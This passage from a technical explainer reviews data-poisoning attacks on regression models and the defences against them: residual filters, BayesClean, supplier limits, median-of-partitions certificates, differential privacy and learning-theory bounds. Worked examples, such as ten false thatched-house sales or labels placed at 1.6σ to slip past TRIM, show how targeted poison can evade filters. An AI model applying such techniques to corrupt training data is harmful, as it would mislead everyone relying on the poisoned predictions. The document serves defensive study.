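| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | Linear, neural network |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 | Linear |
| Appliance energy use | 9,868 | 16 | Linear |

The neural networks had two small hidden layers. The researchers averaged each result over ten random splits of the data and reported a *defence gain*, the percentage by which a defence reduced the poisoned model's test MSE. A negative gain means that the defence made the model worse.

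Stealthier attacks did less damage to undefended models, but the filters worked poorly against them. At α = 0.1, where the attacker cares mostly about stealth, most defences had a negative gain. Even at α = 1, some helped only when less than about 15% of the data was poisoned. Undefended neural networks had larger errors than linear models, and on the loan data the defences also worked less well for neural networks.

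Some of these failures may reflect the settings. The researchers made the filters reject 40% of the records, whatever the true poisoned fraction. When 7.5% of the records were poisoned, a filter that caught all of them would still have discarded genuine records amounting to about a third of the dataset. They also ran Proda with groups of five, although the smallest dataset had 13 features, for which Wen and colleagues' rule would require at least 14 records per group. The tests therefore show how TRIM and Proda can perform when a developer has to guess the settings, rather than how well they would do with ideal ones.

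### Why a filter can leave a worse model

Once there are enough poisoned records to pull the model towards them, the genuine records have the larger residuals, and a filter based on residuals starts to remove genuine records instead. In an artificial example, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned records, but it still began to miss some when about 24% of the records were poisoned.

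A residual filter can also do harm when there is no poison. It keeps the records that agree with the current fit, so any accidental error in that fit tends to survive. For a large clean dataset with normally distributed noise, a TRIM filter that discards 40% of the records gives coefficients with nearly eight times the variance of ordinary least squares. Discarding 40% at random would increase the variance by only two thirds. In the earlier example with ten features and 1,000 records, the filter would raise the MSE on new data by about 7%. The harm is greater when a model has more coefficients for the same number of records.

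Filtering can also lower a model's error on real data, because real data contain honest mistakes. In tests by Jagielski and colleagues on house prices, LASSO with TRIM had a test MSE 6.4% lower than LASSO trained on the clean data. Before relying on a filter, a developer can run it on trusted data to measure any loss of accuracy.

### Using the model's own uncertainty

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a filter called BayesClean, which doesn't require an assumed poisoned fraction. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a standard deviation s as well as a value:

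s² = noise variance + x′Σx,

where Σ describes the uncertainty in the coefficients. BayesClean estimates the noise variance from the whole dataset, including any poison. It accepts records whose labels are within 0.5s of the prediction, flags those between 0.5s and 1.5s for inspection, and rejects the rest. In the experiments, the researchers rejected the flagged records too.

When poisoned records conflict with genuine ones, the estimated noise rises and the accepted band widens, so the filter discards fewer genuine records than it would with a fixed band. BayesClean was competitive with the other defences when the poisoned fraction was low and the attack was aggressive. It did better than most of them when the poisoned fraction exceeded about 20% to 30%, even against stealthy attacks. For neural networks, where the same linear model screened the data, it was competitive in most cases, although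 some gains were negative.

| Defence | What the developer must supply | Results against the indiscriminate attacks |
|---|---|---|
| TRIM | Number of poisoned records | Good at low poisoned fractions, poor at high ones |
| Huber | Threshold for large residuals | Poor on every dataset except appliance energy |
| SEVER | Number of records to remove | Similar to TRIM |
| Proda | Poisoned fraction and group size | Similar to TRIM |
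| DUTI | Trusted records and number to reject | Good except on Boston house prices, where it had eight trusted records |
| BayesClean | Width of the accepted band | More stable, and better than most at high poisoned fractions |

BayesClean keeps only records within half a standard deviation of the prediction, so it would discard about 62% of a clean dataset with normally distributed noise. A linear filter may also discard genuine records that follow a curve a neural network could have learned.

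The rule as printed also appears to contain a mistake. It compares the absolute value of the label with the absolute value of the band's upper edge, so it would accept a label of −2 when the prediction is +2. The paper's text describes a band around the prediction, and the calculations below use that band.

### What happens when the attack has one target

None of these experiments tested a filter against an attack on a single prediction. What follows is an inference from how linear models behave, not a published result.

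Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that targeted attacks on linear regression also change predictions for other points, so a defender can look for those changes. But the earlier formula for the least side damage shows that they can be very small when the target is unusual, and most filters examine the records rather than changes in predictions.

In the earlier example of 1,000 house sales, ten were of houses with thatched roofs. Adding ten false thatched sales with labels 3σ above the clean prediction raises the predicted price of a thatched house by 1.5σ. Each false sale then has a residual of 1.5σ, and about 13% of ordinary genuine sales have larger residuals. The genuine thatched sales are now 1.5σ below the prediction on average and also vary with their own noise, so they tend to fit worse than the false sales.

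| Defence | Records discarded | Remaining shift for a thatched house |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.5σ |
| Huber, threshold of 1.35σ | None | About 1.8σ |
| TRIM, told that ten records are poisoned | Ten genuine sales, about two of them thatched | About 1.8σ |
| SEVER, one round removing ten records | About five genuine thatched sales and five false ones | About 1.9σ |
| BayesClean | All ten false sales, and eight or nine of the ten genuine thatched ones | About 1.4σ |

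These are averages for normally distributed noise. BayesClean removes all the false sales but hardly corrects the prediction, because the few genuine thatched sales it keeps have unusually high prices, close to the poisoned prediction. In about one case in five, it would keep no thatched sales. If Proda draws groups of 11 records, about 80% of the groups contain no thatched sale, so the models fitted to those groups can't be used to estimate how a thatched roof affects price.

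A stricter filter helps only until the attacker adjusts. TRIM would remove these false sales if it discarded 40% of the data, because it would then keep only residuals below about 0.84σ. But the attacker could place the labels 1.6σ away instead of 3σ. This would move the prediction by 0.8σ without a filter and by about 1.5σ with the strict one, because TRIM would keep all ten false sales and discard seven or eight of the genuine thatched ones.

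The theoretical guarantee for TRIM does not rule out this outcome. Jagielski and colleagues prove that if TRIM finds the best possible subset, its model fits most of the genuine records almost as well as the clean model does. If the ratio of poisoned to genuine records is 1%, the guarantee covers 99% of the genuine records. In this example, the guarantee can leave out ten sales, which could be the ten thatched ones.

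Screening is difficult because ten thatched sales fit one price level, ten fit another, and nothing in the features or labels shows which group is genuine. A developer needs outside information to decide. DUTI can provide it, but only if a trusted record covers the disputed feature. A random sample of 30 of the 1,000 genuine sales has a 74% chance of containing no thatched house, so it is better to verify records near the predictions that matter most than to choose them at random.

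### Checking the records behind one prediction

An influence review starts from a prediction and works back to the records that determine it. In a linear model, the developer ranks the training records by the absolute size of their label weights. For other models, they can list the nearest neighbours, the records in the same leaf, or the records with the largest estimated influence. When the prediction is for a thatched house, the 20 thatched sales rank first, each with about 5% of the weight. Ranking by residual would not single out the false sales, because their residuals are ordinary.

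The next step is to refit the model without the suspicious records and see how far the prediction moves. Removing them one at a time reveals little. Removing one of the ten false thatched sales lowers the prediction by only 0.08σ, while removing all ten lowers it by 1.5σ. An older defence called RONI (Reject on Negative Impact) has this weakness because it tests each record separately. It also measures the effect on overall validation error, which would hardly change in a targeted attack. Jagielski and colleagues found that RONI could make a poisoned model worse, raising its MSE by 18% in one test of an indiscriminate attack.

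It is more useful to remove all the records from one supplier, device or delivery date at once and refit the model. The warfarin dataset has 59 contributors, so 59 refits would show how much every prediction depends on each contributor. In the ten-feature example, removing a random 1.7% of the records typically moves an ordinary prediction by about 0.013σ. If removing one supplier moves a prediction by 1.5σ, that supplier's records are worth checking.

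A large shift does not prove that the supplier is dishonest. If a single agent had reported all ten genuine thatched sales, removing that agent's records would move the prediction just as far in the other direction. The review shows that two suppliers disagree, but the developer needs sale contracts or land-registry entries to find out which is right. The review can also miss an attack spread across several apparently unrelated suppliers. Since reviewing every prediction in detail is seldom practical, the developer can start with those that would cause the most harm if wrong, those that depend on few records, and those that moved sharply after retraining.

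### Limiting and tracing sources

Limiting how much data each supplier can contribute reduces the damage any one of them can do. A limit on each supplier's share of the whole dataset is not enough, because ten false sales are only 1% of the data but half of the thatched sales. The developer can also limit each supplier's share of the records with a particular code, or of the total label weight behind a prediction. If the dishonest supplier could add only two thatched sales to the ten genuine ones, the prediction would move by 0.5σ instead of 1.5σ.

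Such limits can exclude useful data. A specialist clinic may have treated most of the patients with a rare genetic variant, and ignoring some of its records would make predictions for those patients less accurate. An attacker can also evade the limit by registering as several suppliers. For sensors, it may be better to apply the limit to each manufacturer or software version than to each device, since devices of the same make often share vulnerabilities.

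None of this is possible unless the developer knows where each record came from. The developer should keep a provenance log of who supplied each record, when it arrived, which device or document it came from, and who changed it afterwards. If a supplier later proves dishonest, the developer can find and remove all of that supplier's records. They can also identify the last model trained before those records arrived and use it as a reference.

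Provenance records can show where a label came from, but not whether it is true. If a dishonest clinic signs a false dose, the digital signature can still prove that the clinic sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. In the Colorado rain-gauge case, a perfect log would have traced the false readings to the right gauges, but detecting the fraud would still have required independent evidence, such as readings from nearby gauges or an inspection.

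### The cost to genuine minorities

Filters are most likely to discard genuine records from small groups that the model already predicts badly. Suppose 1% of patients have a variant that the model doesn't include, and their correct doses lie 2σ above its predictions on average. A filter that discards the worst-fitting 1% of records would remove about 25% of these patients, and one that discards 40% would remove about 88%. Retraining on the remaining data would make it harder to discover that the group needs different doses, and the overall test error would hardly change.

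Reviews that focus on rare codes have a milder version of the same problem, since they subject honest records from small groups to more checks and delays. But a reviewer can confirm a record and keep it, whereas an automatic filter removes it. Holding unusual records for verification is therefore safer than deleting them. The developer should also compare rejection rates between groups and use verified records from each small group to test the model trained on the filtered data, because those records may be the only evidence that the filter has removed honest data rather than poison.

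## Guaranteeing that a prediction cannot move far

A filter can fail when an attacker designs false records to pass it. A certificate proves that one prediction stays within stated bounds no matter what a limited number of poisoned records contain, so it doesn't depend on detecting them. The most widely applicable method for regression works with any kind of model. It trains many models on separate parts of the data and returns their median prediction. Each model learns from very little data, which can greatly reduce accuracy.

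### What a certificate adds to a test

A poisoning test gives a lower bound on the worst case, since a stronger attack than those it tries may exist, and a certificate gives an upper bound. If a test with ten added records moves a predicted dose by 3 milligrams, and a certificate shows that no ten added records can move it by more than 8, the worst case is between 3 and 8 milligrams. For changed labels in a linear model, the exact range calculated earlier gives the worst case directly.

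*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calls a method sound if every guarantee it gives is true, and complete if it confirms every guarantee that is true. A certificate from an unsound method is worthless. An incomplete method can still be useful, but it may fail to certify a prediction that is safe.

A certificate applies only to the stated number of records, kinds of change and training procedure. It limits how far a prediction can move, not how wrong it can be. For example, a model that ignores its data and predicts 30 milligrams for every patient would have a perfect certificate, even if its predictions were inaccurate.

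### The median of many models

Suppose a developer splits the training data into 101 parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part, and returns the median of the 101 predictions, which is the 51st in order from lowest to highest.

An attacker now adds ten records. Each goes into one part, so at least 91 models stay unchanged. The attacker can raise the median the most by turning ten of the lowest 51 predictions into very high ones, which makes the 61st clean prediction the new median. Making ten high predictions very low can similarly bring the median down to the 41st clean prediction. Whatever the ten records contain, the median stays between the 41st and the 61st clean predictions.

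With T models (T odd) and k added records, the result stays between the clean predictions in positions

(T + 1)/2 − k and (T + 1)/2 + k.

With 101 models, the guarantee ends at 50 records, because 51 could change more than half of the models.

The same argument applies when a developer has only data that already contain the false records, because removing ten records also changes at most ten models. If at most ten of the current records are false, the median prediction from clean data would lie between the 41st and 61st of the current predictions.

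The width of this range depends on how closely the models agree. If their predictions are normally distributed with standard deviation τ, ten records can move the median by about 0.25τ, 25 records by 0.66τ and 45 records by 1.6τ. But if half the models predict about 20 milligrams and the other half about 40, the 41st and 61st predictions fall in different groups, and ten records could move the median by 20 milligrams.

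*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) introduced this method for regression. Some existing certified classifiers had many models vote on a class, and the paper showed that the same proofs cover regression if the median replaces the majority vote. To check whether a price can rise above 450 thousand euros, for example, the developer counts each model as a vote for "at most 450" or "more than 450". If 90 of the 101 models predict at most 450, the attacker has to change 40 of them to push the median above 450, so the prediction is certified against 39 changes.

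### Choosing the rule for the split

The rule must assign each record to a part using only that record's contents. A hash function, which computes a number from those contents, can do this. If the developer instead assigned records to the parts in turn, following file order, one inserted record would shift every later record into a different part and could change nearly every model.

Preparing the data for all the models together causes the same problem. If the developer rescales the features using the average of the whole dataset, one extreme record affects every model. Hammoudeh and Lowd skipped this step for their ensembles. They also fixed the random seeds, because the proof requires that the same part of the data always produces the same model.

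Altering one record may change two parts, because a false price can change the record's hash and move it from one part to another. Ten altered records could therefore change 20 models, and the range would widen to run from the 31st to the 71st prediction. If the developer instead assigns records by an identifier that the attacker can't change, such as a land-registry number, each alteration affects only one model.

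The same argument applies if the data are split by supplier. For the warfarin data, the developer could train one model for each of the 59 contributors and return the median prediction, which is the 30th in order of size. One dishonest clinic could then move the result no further than the 29th or 31st prediction, however many false records it sent. A split by supplier would protect better than a random split against a large supplier, provided that nobody can register as several suppliers. But clinics differ in their patients and practices, so their models would probably disagree more than models trained on random parts of the data.

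### What the split costs

Each of the 101 models is trained on about 1% of the data. Whether this hurts accuracy depends on how much data is needed to train a model. Suppose the ten-feature linear model from earlier has 101,000 training records, so each part contains 1,000. A model trained on one part predicts the typical target with a standard error of 0.1σ, as before. The median of the 101 predictions has a standard error of about 0.0125σ, which is negligibly worse than the 0.01σ for one model trained on all the records.

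In return, the median keeps ten added records from moving the typical prediction by more than about 0.025σ, however extreme their labels are. In a single least-squares model trained on all the data, ten copies of the target would move its prediction by 0.003σ if their labels were 3σ away, but by about 1σ if their labels were 1,000σ away. The median therefore helps most when nothing else limits the labels.

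With only 1,000 records, each of the 101 models would be trained on about ten, fewer than its 11 coefficients. The developer would have to use fewer parts and accept a smaller budget.

Splitting the data can make predictions for houses with rare features inaccurate, even when the dataset is large. Ten sales of thatched houses can reach at most ten of the 101 models. The other models have no data on thatched roofs, so the ten sales barely affect the median. This is part of how the split protects unusual targets, but it also discards what the data show about them. If a thatched roof really changes the price by 5σ, the prediction for a thatched house will be wrong by nearly 5σ, and the certificate will still be valid.

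### How many predictions could be certified

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their methods on five regression datasets. They counted a prediction as certified if it would stay within a fixed margin of the true label after a given number of additions or deletions. A prediction could fail because the clean model was already wrong or because an attacker could move it too far. These figures concern targeted attacks, calculated separately for each prediction, and come from the plain partition method with the largest number of models tested:

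| Dataset | Margin | Within margin, one ordinary model | Models and records per model | Certified against one change | Certified against more changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames house prices | 15% | 90% | 251, with about 10 each | 63% | 52% for 20 changes (0.8% of records) |
| Austin house prices | 15% | 71% | 701, with about 17 each | 44% | 25% for 80 (0.7%) |
| Diamond prices | 15% | 74% | 1,001, with about 48 each | 75% | 25% for 300 (0.6%) |
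| Ground temperature | 3 °C | 86% | 3,001, with about 103 each | 87% | 26% for 1,200 (0.4%) |
| Life expectancy | 3 years | 93% | 201, with about 13 each | 63% | 47% for 30 (1.2%) |

The diamond and temperature models used ridge regression, and splitting the data did not measurably reduce their accuracy. The other three used boosted trees, which need more data, and their share of predictions within the margin fell by roughly 27 to 30 percentage points. The Ames ensemble did surprisingly well given that it had about ten sales per model and 253 columns.

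Using fewer parts can make predictions more accurate, but it lowers the maximum number of changes a certificate can cover. With 25 models on the Ames data, 82% of predictions were certified against one change and 57% against eight, but no certificate could cover more than 12. With 125 models, 63% were certified against ten changes, which was more than with 25 models. It therefore makes sense to decide how many changes to guard against, then choose the number of models that certifies the most predictions against that many.

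Hammoudeh and Lowd also certified a nearest-neighbour method that returns the median label of the closest half of the training records. Each added record can replace only one neighbour, so moving the median takes many added records. On the Ames data, this method certified 54% of predictions against one change and 40% against 80 changes, about 3% of the records. On the diamond data, where a neighbourhood that large contains many diamonds very unlike the target, it certified only 16% against one change.

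### When changing one model takes several records

The basic proof assumes that one record can make a model predict anything. This is true for a least-squares model when the attacker can use unrestricted values. In other cases the assumption overstates the attacker's power, and counting how many changes each model needs gives a stronger certificate. Suppose all 101 models predict a price below the limit, and the attacker needs three changes to push any one of them above it. Pushing 51 models above it takes 153 changes, so the prediction is certified against 152 changes instead of 50.

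Hammoudeh and Lowd retrained each model with every record left out in turn, to find the models whose prediction no single deletion pushes past the limit. An attacker needs at least two deletions to do that to one of these models. The resulting certificate is much stronger than the basic method's but covers only deletions. On the temperature data, this method certified 36% of predictions against 1,800 deletions, while the basic method certified none against 1,800 changes. On a single processor core, training 51 models on the Austin data took about seven hours with this method and under two minutes with the basic one.

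According to the paper's abstract, up to 50% of predictions can be certified when 1% of the training set is corrupt. That figure comes from a variant that counts deletions in this way. Methods that also cover additions came close to 50% on the Ames and life-expectancy data, but an assessor worried about false records should check which kind of change a quoted figure covers.

The same variant lets the models share data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduced this idea for classifiers. The developer cuts the data into small blocks and uses each block to train several models. One false record affects several models, but there are many more models. On the Ames data, sharing raised the proportion certified against 20 changes from 52% to 56%, and required 17 times as many models.

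More recent work directly calculates how much poisoning it takes to change each model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) does this for false labels in classification, including for sufficiently wide neural networks. It found that an ensemble of robust models could give stronger guarantees with only a few parts than with very many. Using fewer, larger parts would help in regression, where small parts are the main drawback. For linear regression, a developer could already combine this calculation with an ensemble, because the ranking of label weights described earlier gives the smallest number of false labels that moves each model past a limit. No published test of this combination seems to exist.

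### Following the poison through training

A certificate for a single ordinary model avoids splitting the data. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, calculate a range that must contain each of the model's parameters, whatever the attacker does. Each training step uses a batch of records, and the method updates the ranges at every step:

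1. Before training, each range is a single point, because the developer knows the starting values.
2. For each record in the batch, the method bounds the record's pull on the parameters (its gradient) for every combination of parameters in the current ranges.
3. It assumes that the attacker has altered up to n records in the batch, and picks the n that could change the total pull most.
4. It moves the lower end of each range by the most downward step possible and the upper end by the most upward one.

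After the last step, the method bounds the prediction for the target over all parameters in the final ranges. If the attacker can insert arbitrary records, the developer must also cap the size of each record's gradient during training, because one record could otherwise make the ranges infinite.

The ranges are always valid, but they become too wide. The simplest model with this problem has one parameter b, which it predicts for every input. Each training step moves b a fraction α of the way towards the average label. If two possible values of b differ by w before a step, they differ by (1 − α)w afterwards, because both move towards the same average. But the method calculates the ends of the range separately. It combines the lowest b with the strongest downward pull, which occurs only at the highest b, and so gets a width of (1 + α)w.

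With α = 0.02 and the same small label changes allowed at each step, the calculated range after 100 steps is about seven times as wide as the true one. After 500 steps, it is about 20,000 times as wide. Networks add another source of overestimation, because the n records that would most harm one parameter are seldom the worst for all the others. Sosnin and colleagues say that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual.

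They tested the method on two regression tasks. For a small network that predicts household electricity use, they bounded the test MSE, so the result concerns indiscriminate attacks. The bounds were looser when the attacker could alter more records or change each one by a larger amount, and when the network was larger. Larger batches tightened them. For a network that predicts steering angles from camera images, they retrained only the final layers on new footage and allowed the attacker to falsify labels. They also plotted bounds on this network's individual predicted angles, which are needed to assess targeted attacks.

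The budget n applies to each batch, so a certificate for n = 100 allows for up to 100 false records in every batch. It therefore covers an attacker with 100 false records in total, but is looser than necessary for that attacker. On a standard set of handwritten digits with flipped labels, the method never certified more predictions than a partition ensemble. However, the ensemble consisted of 3,000 models, while calculating the ranges typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

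Two later papers from the same group tighten the bounds with mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation that handles yes-or-no choices, such as whether the attacker alters a given record. The 2025 paper applies it to the ranges at individual training steps. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) combines the attacker's choices, all of training and the final predictions in one problem. The solver tracks the strongest attack found so far and a proven upper limit on the effect of any attack. The answer is exact if the two meet, and the upper limit is a valid certificate even if time runs out first.

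The exact method works only for very small problems. In the regression test, Sosnin and colleagues trained a linear model on 320 diabetes patients with ten features. The attacker could change 50 labels and tried to keep the training error high, so the attack was indiscriminate. On a classification dataset of 100 records, the solver could prove the worst case within an hour for up to five flipped labels, but not for six. The older interval methods gave no useful guarantee in any of these tests.

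All three papers assume that the attacker's changes do not affect the starting weights or the order of the records. A certificate therefore covers only one training run, and a developer who retrains with another random seed needs a new certificate.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence a model, usually so that nobody can learn from the model whether a particular person's data were in the training set. The developer adds random noise during training, so the same data can produce different models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one record and any set of possible outcomes S,

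P(outcome in S | A) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in S | B) + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ mean less influence, but require more noise.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) uses this as a defence by applying it to one changed record at a time. If δ is zero, each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε). Suppose clean training has a 1% chance of producing a model that predicts a dose above 50 milligrams for a certain patient. With ε = 0.1, ten false records can raise this chance to at most about 2.7%, and 30 can raise it to at most about 20%.

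The same reasoning limits the average prediction, if the model's output has a fixed range. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) uses it to bound a classifier's expected confidence for one input, and the steps carry over to a predicted number. Suppose doses can range from 0 to 100 milligrams, and clean training gives the patient 30 milligrams on average. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the average after poisoning must stay within these limits:

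| Poisoned records | Lowest average dose | Highest average dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.1 mg | 33.2 mg |
| 5 | 18.2 mg | 49.5 mg |
| 10 | 11.0 mg | 74.2 mg |
| 20 | 4.1 mg | 90.5 mg |

At 20 records, the guarantee is almost useless. With ε = 1, the limits shown here for ten records would apply to a single record. To withstand 100 records as well as this model withstands ten, the developer would need ε = 0.01 and correspondingly more noise. A positive δ weakens the bound further, because δ is multiplied by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) for k records.

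These limits are worst cases over all possible datasets, so the real effect of poisoning may be much smaller. They also describe an average over the noise, whereas the developer deploys one model. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) similarly notes that differential privacy gives a guarantee about an overall measure such as accuracy, while partition methods give one for each prediction. The partition method therefore better suits a developer worried about one patient's dose, though privacy is a useful addition if the developer needs it anyway.

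### The best that any learner can do

Each certificate applies to a particular training method. Learning theorists have also studied how well the best possible method could do against an attacker who knows the target, but their results are for classification.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who can corrupt a fraction η of the training records and tries to cause an error on one test input. The developer wants to do as well as the best rule in some set, such as all linear rules. The set's VC dimension, d, measures its flexibility and equals the number of coefficients for linear rules. The paper shows that if some rule in the set makes no errors on clean data, the lowest achievable error rate under attack is of order dη.

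Real data seldom follow a perfect rule. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the attacker can then force an extra error of order √(dη) beyond that of the best rule, and that a suitable method can keep it to that order. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, ten coefficients and a poisoned fraction of 0.1% give an extra error of 1% when a perfect rule exists and 10% when none does. Without a perfect rule, halving the extra error requires cutting the poisoned fraction to a quarter.

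To reach this rate, the learner has to make random choices. Hanneke and colleagues showed that an attacker can push a deterministic learner's error rate close to 100% with little poison. For example, suppose 1,000 training records have the same features as the target, and about half are labeled 1 and the rest 0. The target's label is equally likely to be either, so even the best rule is wrong half the time. A deterministic learner might predict the majority label. An attacker who knows the target's label and can change 50 records can nearly always make the wrong label the majority, so the learner is nearly always wrong.

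Now suppose the learner draws a random number between 0 and 1, and predicts 1 if the share of records labelled 1 exceeds it. Changing 50 labels moves that share by only 0.05, so the error rate rises from about 50% to 55%. The same is true even if the attacker sees the random number first, because the 50 changes alter the prediction only when the number falls in the 0.05 gap between the original share and the altered one. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that their general bound also holds when the attacker can see the learner's random choices.

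Regression doesn't necessarily have this problem. A learner that predicts the average of the 1,000 labels would change its prediction from 0.5 to 0.55, even without randomness, but one that predicts the median could jump from 0 to 1. No one seems to have published an optimal rate for targeted poisoning of regression, so an assessor can't use the classification formulas to work out how far a dose or price could move.

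In 2022, Balcan, Blum, Hanneke and Sharma showed how a classifier can guarantee that a prediction is correct as long as the corruption stays below a stated level. *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (October 2026) begins to adapt this problem to regression, noting that nobody can realistically guarantee an exact number in the same way. It starts with functions that satisfy a Lipschitz condition, meaning that the output can't change by more than L for each unit of distance between inputs.

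The invented house sales show why such a condition helps. Suppose the true prices of two houses never differ by more than 5 thousand euros for each square metre of difference in size, and honest records contain no noise. The sale of the 140-square-metre house at 420 thousand then implies that a 130-square-metre house is worth between 370 and 470 thousand. The 120-square-metre sale at 350 thousand implies a price between 300 and 400 thousand. If all five sales are honest, the price must lie between 370 and 400 thousand. If one sale may be false, the price only has to be consistent with four of the five, which widens the range to between 300 and 460 thousand.

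Unlike the other certificates, this one bounds the true price, not just how far a model's prediction can move. But the developer has to know L, and noise in real labels would widen the range further.
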